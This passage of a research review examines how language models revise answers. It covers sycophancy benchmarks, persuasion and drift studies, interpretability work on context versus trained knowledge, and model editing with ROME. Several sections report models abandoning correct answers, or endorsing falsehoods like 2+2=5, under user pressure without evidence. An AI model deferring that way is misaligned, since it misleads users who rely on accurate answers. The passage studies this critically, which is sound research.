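| B | 45 | 45 | 45% | 0 |
| C | 10 | 80 | 45% | −70 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A, B and C have the same overall revision rate, although only A revises well. The difference between the revision rates for evidence and for pressure distinguishes those three, but it is the same for B and D, so a study should report both rates.

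*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) defines an Evidence Sensitivity Index as the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model makes a substantial update, minus the same share for conversations without new evidence. When models saw only the current conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.51, GPT-4o +0.38 and Llama-3-8B +0.14. But the updates are to the model's estimate of what *the user* believes. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow a person's changing opinions, and is little evidence of how it revises its own answers. The paper also claims that evidence sensitivity was weakest on politics for all three top models, though in its own table Claude scores higher on politics than on personal values or products.

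Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test the model's own answers in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. If the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one ("I think the answer is...") and asks, "Are you sure?" If the first answer is wrong, the model gets a reference note supporting the right one. The table gives percentages averaged over four sets of questions.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note | Corrected it when the note began "I think" |
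|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Both Llama models changed their answers under pressure more often than they corrected them when given evidence. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different questions, and a correction counts only if the new answer is right. Some of the notes given as evidence may also have been poor. On questions about common misconceptions, no model corrected more than about 17% of its errors after reading a note drawn from a Wikipedia page.

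All four models were less likely to accept the same note when it was presented as the user's own opinion (last column), which is surprising if one thinks of them as always siding with the user.

### One proposition in four versions

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, avoid the mismatch between questions by keeping the proposition fixed, for example that a patient should receive antibiotics. The prompt contains either a relevant finding or an uninformative remark that leans the same way. It also contains a stakeholder, such as a manager, who either pushes for a conclusion or stays neutral. Combining these gives four versions of each scenario. If $\tau(a,b)$ measures how far the answers in version $a$ have moved towards the favoured conclusion compared with version $b$, the effects of evidence and pressure are

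$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tau(\text{evidence},\ \text{neither}) + \tau(\text{both},\ \text{pressure})\big]$$

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tau(\text{pressure},\ \text{neither}) + \tau(\text{both},\ \text{evidence})\big]$$

Across 36 scenarios, when Qwen3-8B was asked whether it supported the proposition, opposed it or was uncertain, $E$ was 0.35 and $P$ was 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it was asked how strongly it recommended the action, $E$ was −0.04 and $P$ was 0.18. The same model therefore appears to respond more to evidence than to pressure on the first measure, and more to pressure on the second. This difference may be partly reasonable, since what a manager wants can affect what should be done without affecting what is true.

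Pressure can also move a model's answer away from what the stakeholder wants, which is still a response to something irrelevant. Llama-3.1-8B's stated probabilities moved an average of 8.6 points against the conclusion the stakeholder wanted. When Guo and Cui told Gemma-3-12B to disregard pressure, its movement in the requested direction fell by 9.0 points, but its total movement in either direction rose by 6.7 points.

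These figures depend heavily on the baseline. The effect of pressure on Qwen's verdicts was +0.08 when the baseline was a neutral stakeholder who gave no advice, and −0.13 when it was one who encouraged the model to go by the evidence. Random variation also affects the results. Llama gave the same verdict in all three runs of an identical prompt only 48.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Qwen. Some of Llama's answers would therefore have changed without any challenge, and an experimenter has to measure how many.

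### When is it reasonable to defer to a user?

Switching to the user's answer is not a fault if the user is better informed. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the user's answer 5%. The odds are then 18 to 1 in favour of the model's answer over the user's. Suppose also that the user is right on 80% of such questions and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong options at random. The user is then $0.8/(0.2/9) = 36$ times as likely to give this answer when it is correct as when the model's answer is correct. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the user's answer, so the model should switch.

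But people's mistakes aren't random. If half of all mistaken users choose this answer, the factor falls to $0.8/0.1 = 8$, and the model should keep its own answer. To show that a model defers too much, a study has to control for the user's reliability, how common the mistake is and the model's initial confidence. It also has to test the same claim from an equally reliable third party, to isolate the effect of the claim coming from the user.

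Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, control several of these. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 exam questions the models could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source named different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

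This looks more like weighing evidence than flattery. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The user is not obviously more likely than anyone else to know the answer to an exam question, so this extra deference is the best candidate for sycophancy in the strict sense.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which the researchers take as evidence that the models aren't just accommodating an audience. I think this evidence is weaker than it seems, because training that rewarded agreement could have left a habit that no longer depends on who is reading.

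*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with what Bayes' rule gives from the models' own probability estimates. The researchers ask a model how probable an outcome is, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, and how probable a new fact would be with and without that outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state once it has the fact. The researchers ask for that probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user.

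Replacing the stranger with the user raised the log-odds by only 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.08 in GPT-4o-mini, which multiplies the odds by less than 1.1 (with natural logarithms). In Llama-3.2-1B the increase was 1.16, which more than triples the odds. In GPT-4o-mini, the stranger's opinion had already added 0.32, so in a test without the stranger, the whole effect would have seemed specific to the user, when most of it came from including anyone's opinion.

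The user's opinion tended to increase a model's error when the model had already adjusted too much for the new fact, and to reduce it when the model had adjusted too little. A model can therefore get closer to the right probability by agreeing for no good reason. But the Bayesian standard includes the new fact but not the opinion, so if the opinion is itself evidence, a model that gives it reasonable weight is marked as making an error.

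### Less sycophantic or more stubborn?

A developer could eliminate sycophancy by making a model ignore all objections, and something like this seems to happen in practice. In a test where half of the claims were correct and the model's first answer was wrong, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Sonnet was much easier both to correct and to mislead. Neither model resembles model A in the invented table.

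System prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. This reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in sycophancy (0.87 in the four recent models).

Ma and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they fine-tuned models to resist pressure. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 53.7 points less often after being given a reference note. The drop in corrections isn't inevitable, because on questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6. Training models both to resist pressure and to correct their errors helped but didn't reliably achieve both. Training against pressure made Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least to begin with,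 yield more on all four sets of questions.

### Arguing a model out of two plus two

Some claims should be especially hard to dislodge because so much else depends on them. Giving up $2+2=4$, for example, would undermine the rest of arithmetic. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to persuade models of five false claims: that two plus two is five, that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was fake and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

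Each conversation included up to twenty challenges, none of which contained evidence about the claim itself. Some were appeals to friendship ("trust me"). Others were arguments that a model has only absorbed its training data and so knows nothing, or built on small concessions the model had already made. All eight models from October 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Of the eight successors tested in February 2026, some, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship but later gave way to the argument that a system unable to check its own reasoning can't reject any particular claim.

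That argument applies equally to every claim, including the user's, so it gives no reason to prefer five to four. At most it supports suspending judgement about everything. Sokol and colleagues count suspending judgement as a failure alongside endorsing the false claim, which seems harsh. A philosophy student may admit that they can't refute the sceptic and still count their change correctly. It would be more telling if a model that had "accepted" a flat Earth then gave wrong answers to ordinary questions about time zones. GPT-4o went on to describe ships and sunsets on a flat Earth, but a model telling a story would do the same.

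The study counts a model as giving way if it did so in any of five runs, and doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. It didn't test people with the same script, or include trivial facts to see whether models give those up sooner. The paper is also inconsistent about whether conversations stopped when a model gave way or continued for all twenty turns.

The newer models held out longer, but developers have trained recent models against sycophancy, so the improvement might not extend to unfamiliar kinds of pressure. This study also can't show whether the newer models have better judgement or are just more stubborn, since neither generation received any real evidence. Shapira and colleagues did vary the support for a claim, and found that resisting users and resisting good sources went together in two older open-weight models as well as in the four recent ones. Claude Sonnet 5's 78%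 also shows that a recent model can still be very easy to sway.

### Drift over long conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to accept risky requests, then asked again after ten rounds of argument with another model. In a two-sided debate, GPT-5 changed its stated view 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. In other trials, the second model used one assigned style of persuasion. The table shows the percentage of views that changed.

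| Style of persuasion | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 29.3 | 38.3 |
| Social norms | 62.9 | 22.4 | 41.1 |
| Views of prominent people | 64.4 | 15.1 | 42.2 |

If the models were mainly following evidence, information should have worked best by a wide margin, but it had only a modest lead for GPT-5 and none for DeepSeek. However, moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to score against, and an appeal to empathy can be a good moral argument. The rates also include any changes that ten rounds of unrelated conversation would have caused.

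Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a view. Claude's choices changed 40.0% of the time after a debate, considerably more often than its stated views did. For GPT-5 and Claude, stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who only asks a model for its opinion could miss much of the change.

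A model's stated views can drift even when no one is arguing with it. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political views and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its views when it researched the topics on the web itself.

A good reasoner would show some change of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues gave experts in neuroscience and social science the results of five related experiments before asking about a new hypothesis, and the experts revised their estimates about half the time. A rate of drift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the added text was relevant to the question.

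### Taking back only what no longer follows

Good revision also has to stop in the right place. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, test this with a puzzle from cognitive science called the suppression task. For example, a model reads that if Ana has a meeting at the ministry, she travels to Malabo, and that she has a meeting. It concludes that she travels to Malabo. Then it gets one of two further premises:

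- "If the planes are flying, Ana travels to Malabo." This suggests that the meeting may not be enough, so the model should now say only that she might travel.
- "If her sister has a birthday, Ana travels to Malabo." This is just another reason to go, so the conclusion should stand.

A model that always retracts would get only the first kind of case right. According to Sokol and colleagues, even large models did little better than chance on such tasks, retracting too readily in some cases and not readily enough in others. Those models are now old, and the scoring is open to dispute because in classical logic an extra premise never cancels a valid conclusion. A model that still concludes that Ana will travel has missed the hint about the planes, but it hasn't made a logical error.

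A test that withdraws a premise would avoid this problem. Suppose one document says the capital has moved to the mainland, and another says the ministries still operate from Malabo. The model concludes from the first that someone in Mongomo could drive to the capital. If the user then shows that the first document is a forgery, the model should retract the claims about the move and the drive but keep the one about the ministries. A model that apologised and retracted all three would still pass if the test covered only the capital.

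## What happens inside the network when context and training disagree?

A model that reads "The capital of France is London" and then answers "London" still has the weights that gave "Paris" before. Its answer doesn't show whether the network computed "Paris" but didn't output it, or never computed it. To find out, researchers change the activations partway through a run and see how this affects the answer.

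### How to intervene in a run

Activation patching uses two runs, for example one that ends in "Paris" and one that ends in "London". The researcher saves the activations from the Paris run, starts the London run, and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carried enough information to change it. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure partial effects with a restoration score, which in this example would be

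$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{London run}}}{d_{\text{Paris run}} - d_{\text{London run}}}$$

where $d$ is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "London". If $d$ is 4 in the Paris run, −2 in the London run and 1 after the patch, then $R = 3/6$, so the patch went halfway.

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The component is often a single attention head. Each attention layer contains several heads, which distribute their attention separately and add their results together. Patching tests whether a component is enough to produce an answer, while ablation tests whether the answer depends on it. The results can differ when, for instance, two heads do the same job, because switching off either one may change nothing.

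Researchers can also look for a direction in the activations that controls the answer. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is the list of activations at some position, then $u \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. The researcher sets this to a chosen value $c$ and leaves everything else in $h$ alone:

$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

If $u \cdot h$ is 2 and $c$ is −6, this method subtracts $8u$. Unlike ordinary activation steering, which adds a fixed amount, it always brings $u \cdot h$ to $c$, whatever the starting value.

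A researcher can see which answer the network favours at an intermediate layer by skipping the remaining layers and converting $h_\ell$ directly into token probabilities, as the network normally does with $h_L$. This measures $h_\ell$ without changing it, and later layers may not use the information it reveals.

### Memory heads and context heads

In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick looked for attention heads that raise the score of the trained answer or the answer in the context. Francesco Ortu and colleagues did similar work in 2024. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing these heads gave only limited control over the answer in both directions. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues had more success in 2024, using a form of patching to find "memory heads" and "context heads", mostly in later layers. They could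 control the model's answer by switching off a chosen set of these heads.

These studies suggest that some heads promote "Paris", others promote "London", and the answer depends on which group has the stronger effect. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found support for part of this account in *Rewired or Gated?*, where they gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models one-sentence falsehoods such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". In the versions without instruction tuning, suppressing the five strongest context heads cut the share of answers that followed the falsehood by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Ablating the same number of random late heads hardly changed it. Suppressing five memory heads raised the share by only 4 to 25 points. The false answer therefore depends heavily on a few heads, while the trained answer seems to have broader support.

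Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to follow the bare falsehood (Llama's rate fell from 67.5% to 26.3%), but in each family, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. The tuned models still followed the falsehood 88% to 99% of the time when it came in a coherent passage.

The division into two kinds of head does not hold when the form of the conflict changes. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b false capitals in either a single sentence or a coherent passage. They found four heads whose removal raised the false capital's probability by 11 to 18 percentage points after a single sentence. After a coherent passage, removing one of those heads lowered it by 13 points, and removing another lowered it by 17. A head's effect therefore depends on its input, which earlier layers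 have already changed in response to the passage.

The effects of switching off several heads don't add up either. After a coherent passage, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%.

Li, Chen and Tong designed a method called JuICE, which runs the model twice. It saves the outputs of a few attention heads during the first run, choosing heads that have a consistent effect across all the kinds of conflict, then adds scaled copies of them during the second. They report that this almost completely reversed the models' tendency to follow the context, even after coherent passages.

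A word can become more probable just because it has appeared in the context. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) studies this effect, called "entrainment", and identifies a set of attention heads responsible for it. "London" could gain some of its advantage this way, without the model treating the context as evidence.

Late heads also matter when a model has learned two conflicting answers in training. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines such cases and finds the most influential heads mostly in the final layers. These heads may help settle several kinds of disagreement. Feed-forward blocks play a part too. In experiments that Jeripity Venkata describes, these blocks overwrote information from the context with trained knowledge.

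### A false capital, layer by layer

Minder and colleagues looked for the point at which a network's computation determines whether it answers from the context or from its training. They fine-tuned models on false passages, each paired with an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that always copied the passage would score zero. After fine-tuning, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights scored 85% to 95%.

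Two prompts state that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital, but one tells the model to ignore the context and the other tells it to use only the context. The model answers "Paris" to the first and "London" to the second. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers could switch the answer in either direction by copying only the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from one run to the other at the last token of the prompt.

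Those layers seem to carry only the choice of source, not the answer itself. In readings from the intermediate layers, "London" remained improbable until after layer 24, even when the patch made it the final answer.

The researchers then traced the answers themselves by keeping the instruction the same and changing the fact. For example, they copied activations from a question about France into one about Italy to see which layers would make "Paris" replace "Rome". The trained answer and the context's answer entered through partly different layers, but neither transferred well without layer 24. They hypothesize that the middle layers record which source to use and layer 24 then loads the matching answer.

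If that is right, it is misleading to picture the two answers competing at the last token in this model, because the choice between them comes before either gets there. Both answers could still be present elsewhere. "London" is in the text, and the activations for the word "France" may already contain "Paris", but patching the last token doesn't test those positions.

Minder and colleagues next searched layer 16 for a single direction that would switch the answer when they swapped its value between the two runs. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value to −6 for the trained answer and 6 for the context's answer. The fine-tuned Llama answered 83% of questions correctly in both settings, compared with 95% when it had written instructions.

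The evidence mostly suggests that fine-tuning did not create this direction. Steering with the same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, far better than that model did with written instructions. The base model, which had never learned to follow instructions, scored 0% without examples, but with ten worked examples it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. However, the direction had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

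Patching from a run that answered "Paris" might also carry over the answer. This method avoids that problem because the setting is −6 for every question. It can't contain "Paris" for one question and "Rome" for another, so the answer has to come from the model itself.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers found it by changing an instruction about which source to use, and they didn't test whether a reliable report changes its value more than an unreliable one. The direction could control only whether the model follows instructions about sources, regardless of the quality of the evidence. The models were generally better at using the context when they could copy the answer. A prompt stating that (5+1)/2 = 7 was easier to follow than one stating that 5+1 = 8, which leaves the model to calculate (5+1)/2 itself.

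### What the picture shows and what the model remembers

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, created the same kind of conflict with recoloured pictures, such as a blue strawberry. They asked three vision-language models with about 7 billion weights either what colour "this" strawberry is or what colour "most" strawberries are. The answer to the second question should still be "red", because one blue strawberry is hardly evidence about most strawberries. The models answered questions about "most" objects correctly 84% to 87% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 38% to 47% with recoloured ones.

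Readings from the intermediate layers of LLaVA-Next often showed "red" becoming more probable before "blue" replaced it near the end. In these cases the context seems to have overridden the trained answer, but many samples showed no such switch. The favoured answer changed at least once in 58% of the colour samples for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

The researchers also derived a steering direction from the contrast between the "this" and "most" questions. On average, it changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the remembered fact to the one shown in the picture.

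Lietzow and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. They asked five models what colour an object is "here" and what colour it is "usually", and analysed only the recoloured pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. Patching identified between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network. The table shows the effect of switching off all the heads that helped to transfer an answer.

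| Model (billions of weights) | Correct about the usual colour, recoloured picture (%) | Usual-colour answers that changed after ablation (%) | Visible-colour answers that changed after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL (3) | 17.7 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-VL (7) | 55.7 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7) | 21.7 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma (3) | 32.4 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma (10) | 44.6 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

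Without these heads, the models could still report the colour in the picture but usually could no longer report the remembered one. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the picture determines the answer unless memory overrides it.

The search may exaggerate this contrast because it compared two questions about the same picture, which favoured heads that respond to the word "usually". When the researchers kept the question the same and compared two pictures instead, ablation changed 1.8% to 40.6% of visible-colour answers, which is still less than its effect on remembered colours. A second set of odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, gave the same pattern with smaller differences, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

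Of the heads that affected the choice, a few late ones wrote a colour into the output, and the rest seemed to direct the flow of information. This fits the finding in Llama that the choice comes before the answer. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, these heads moved about a fifth of their attention from the picture to the text when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they kept attending to the picture but extracted different information from it.

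The two studies seem to disagree about the order of events. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe memory appearing first and the picture then taking over, whereas Lietzow and colleagues found that information from the picture took effect in earlier layers than information from memory. These results may be compatible, because a reading shows which answer is currently strongest in the network, while a patch shows when copied activations are enough to change the final answer. Lietzow and colleagues also left out the cases in which the model wrongly reported the picture's colour, where a late takeover should be most common.

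The idea that models follow the picture by default also doesn't fit the earlier results on altered animals, where models shown five legs answered "four". An unusual colour is probably easier to detect than an extra leg, so the default may depend on how clearly the encoder represents the detail. One test would be to switch off the same heads while a model counts legs. If memory is overriding the picture there too, the model should answer "five" more often.

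### Changing a rule for only some cases

Revising a rule is harder than choosing between two answers, because the revision should change some cases and leave others alone. Park and Choi (2026) propose in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* that a network handles similar inputs through a shared component, which they call a lifted state. An input $i$ activates the component to a degree $a_i$, and the component then contributes $a_i\varphi$ to the result.

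Suppose that $\varphi = 2$ favours the label "positive", and that the numbers 14 and 12 activate the component at 0.9 and 0.8, so their contributions are 1.8 and 1.6. If the network learns that 12 should be "negative" by changing $\varphi$ to −2, the contributions become −1.8 and −1.6, and the label for 14 probably changes too. To change only the label for 12, the network has to activate the component less for 12 or use something else that distinguishes it from 14.

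Park and Choi tested this with made-up labels for whole numbers. The prompt began with eight examples in which even numbers and multiples of 5 were "positive" and multiples of 3 were "negative". None of the examples were multiples of 4, and models often labelled those "positive" too. The researchers then added up to eight multiples of 4 labelled "negative". Across models with 4 to 32 billion weights, accuracy rose on multiples of 4 but fell on other even numbers. It fell less on multiples of 5, which were also "positive", so a general bias towards "negative" doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

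This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the multiples of 5 in the test were all odd and so ended in 5, which makes them easy to tell apart from multiples of 4. The prompt also contained only two even numbers that weren't multiples of 4, compared with as many as eight that were. A careful person might conclude from such a list that even numbers are mostly "negative", so some of the unwanted revision could be a reasonable inference from too few examples.

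Park and Choi measured activations during fine-tuning. While the models learned the first rule, activations for multiples of 4 generally stayed closer to those for other even numbers than to those for the control groups. This relative closeness decreased in all five models once training on the exception began. Changing the weights can therefore help separate cases that the network had treated alike. Park and Choi didn't take the same measurements when the exceptions appeared only in the prompt, and they didn't patch or switch off the components they identified. Their experiments therefore don't show whether evidence in the context creates the internal distinctions that revision needs.

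### Is the trained answer still there?

When the context overrides a trained answer, the weights still hold that answer, and interventions provide good evidence that it also remains available during the same run. Setting a single value makes Llama answer "Paris" despite the passage, and JuICE recovers true capitals after passages that had made them very improbable.

It is harder to tell whether the network had already computed "Paris" before the researchers intervened. In Llama, they set the value at layer 16, before either answer seems to reach the last token, so the intervention may trigger a lookup that would not otherwise have happened. In LLaVA-Next, "red" often appears before "blue" replaces it, which better fits a competition between two answers that are both present.

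*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) describes mathematically how context could change what a network retrieves without altering its memories. In the theory, each stored memory is scored by its similarity to the question plus a bonus from the context. If "Paris" has a similarity score of 3 and "London" has 1, a bonus of 4 for "London" makes it win 5 to 3. When the bonus is removed, "Paris" wins again. The researchers report that Llama-3-8B behaves roughly as the theory predicts when it learns from examples, but they present the theory as a general account of retrieval and don't build it around false documents.

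The claim that the trained answer survives would be wrong if a convincing enough passage made that answer impossible to recover during the run. For instance, the passage might change how the network represents France, so that every later lookup returns "London". Changes at the last token would then fail, but restoring the original activations for "France" might work. An intervention might also insert an answer rather than recover it. Researchers could test for this with facts the model never learned, because a correct answer would then have to come from the intervention.

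The model could have accepted the new answer while retaining the trained one. A person who reads that Equatorial Guinea has moved its capital still remembers Malabo, and needs that memory to name the former capital. What makes the network choose one answer over the other matters more for belief, but the experiments mostly controlled that choice with instructions or by hand. Truth probes address a separate question, whether the model represents the false sentence as true.

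The models in these interventions had at most about 10 billion weights. Outside researchers usually can't repeat the experiments on leading proprietary models, because the experiments require access to the activations. Similar mechanisms appeared in several model families, before and after instruction tuning, which gives some reason to expect them in larger models. But the balance between context and training can shift even within this size range. When a picture showed an object recoloured, the larger Qwen-VL was about three times as likely as the smaller one to give the object's usual colour.

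The experiments also mostly concern short answers that a model gives immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought can name both capitals and compare the sources before it answers. It may then make the choice over many tokens, so an intervention at the final token could come too late to affect the choice.

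## What does editing the weights reveal about how an answer is held?

A prompt leaves the answer "Malabo" in the weights, whereas model editing is meant to replace it. If researchers could find and change only the weights responsible for one fact, and the model then used the new fact as it uses its others, they would learn a good deal about how it held the old one. The edits work surprisingly well, but they show less about storage than they first seemed to.

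### Writing a new value under an old key

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's name to disrupt the answer, then restored the original activations in one place and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut that probability from an average of 27.0% to 8.5%. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the feed-forward outputs of a run of middle layers raised the average probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring the attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

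They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks recall facts about a subject once the network has read its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. The first half of the block turns the activations into a list of numbers $k$, the key. The second half is a matrix $W$, which turns the key into a value $v = Wk$ that the network adds to its running total. An edit takes three steps:

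1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, and average the keys at the name's last token. This gives $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that would make the network give the new answer if the block produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that a tower remains a tower.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

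The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda u^\top, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{u^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the block normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text.

Take an invented block with two-number keys and values. The first number of a value favours "Malabo" and the second favours "Ciudad de la Paz". Equatorial Guinea has the key $(1, 1)$, which returns $(2, 0)$, and the edit should make it return $(0, 2)$. Four other subjects, including the island of Bioko, have the key $(1, 0)$, and a fifth has $(0, 1)$. All five return $(1, 0)$, or "Malabo". The four shared keys make the first direction busier, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, $u = (0.25, 1)$ and $\Lambda = (-2, 2)/1.25 = (-1.6, 1.6)$. Then

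$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.6 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Equatorial Guinea now returns $(0, 2)$, as intended. Bioko returns $(0.6, 0.4)$, which still favours Malabo, though less clearly. The fifth subject returns $(-0.6, 1.6)$, so its answer has flipped unintentionally. Without $C$, the same method would have flipped Bioko and its three companions too.

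For every key $k$, the edit adds the same direction $\Lambda$ to the output, scaled by $u^\top k$, which depends on how closely the key resembles the target. So the edit works like activation steering that switches on when a particular name appears in the input.

Two later methods refine the third step. MEMIT, from the same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the calculation as a least-squares problem, in which some terms preserve old associations and others make the new keys return the new values. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the change to directions that the keys of protected facts don't use. In the example, protecting the key $(1, 0)$ would leave Bioko's value at exactly $(1, 0)$, but the whole change would fall on the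 fifth subject.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for essentially all the edited statements and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

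### A fact can be editable where it isn't stored

The edits generalised best around layer 18 of 48, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

That match holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, already knew. Edits did not work best at the layer where tracing located the answer, although they should if an edit works by replacing a stored answer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing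 result explained another 0.1%.

These two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so failures at that layer must account for much of the variation, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But when they repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

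The running total in a transformer suggests why. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 points to "Malabo", and an edit makes layer 6 subtract 5. The answer changes, although layer 6 never held the old fact and layer 16 still does. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which an edit at one layer overrides what other layers contribute. (In a real network, the change at layer 6 would also alter what layer 16 receives, so the numbers wouldn't simply add up.)

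A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the answer was stored there before or that the old answer is gone. It would be better evidence of where the answer was stored if editing the traced layer worked clearly better than editing others, but in GPT-J it doesn't. Causal tracing still has some use, since Meng and colleagues used it to identify the last token of the subject's name, which proved the best place to edit. Some researchers no longer use it to choose a layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, uses ROME to edit moral judgements at the default layer set in a software package.

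### One new sibling, six questions

Paraphrases of the edited sentence are an easy test of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested facts related to the edited one. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
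| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
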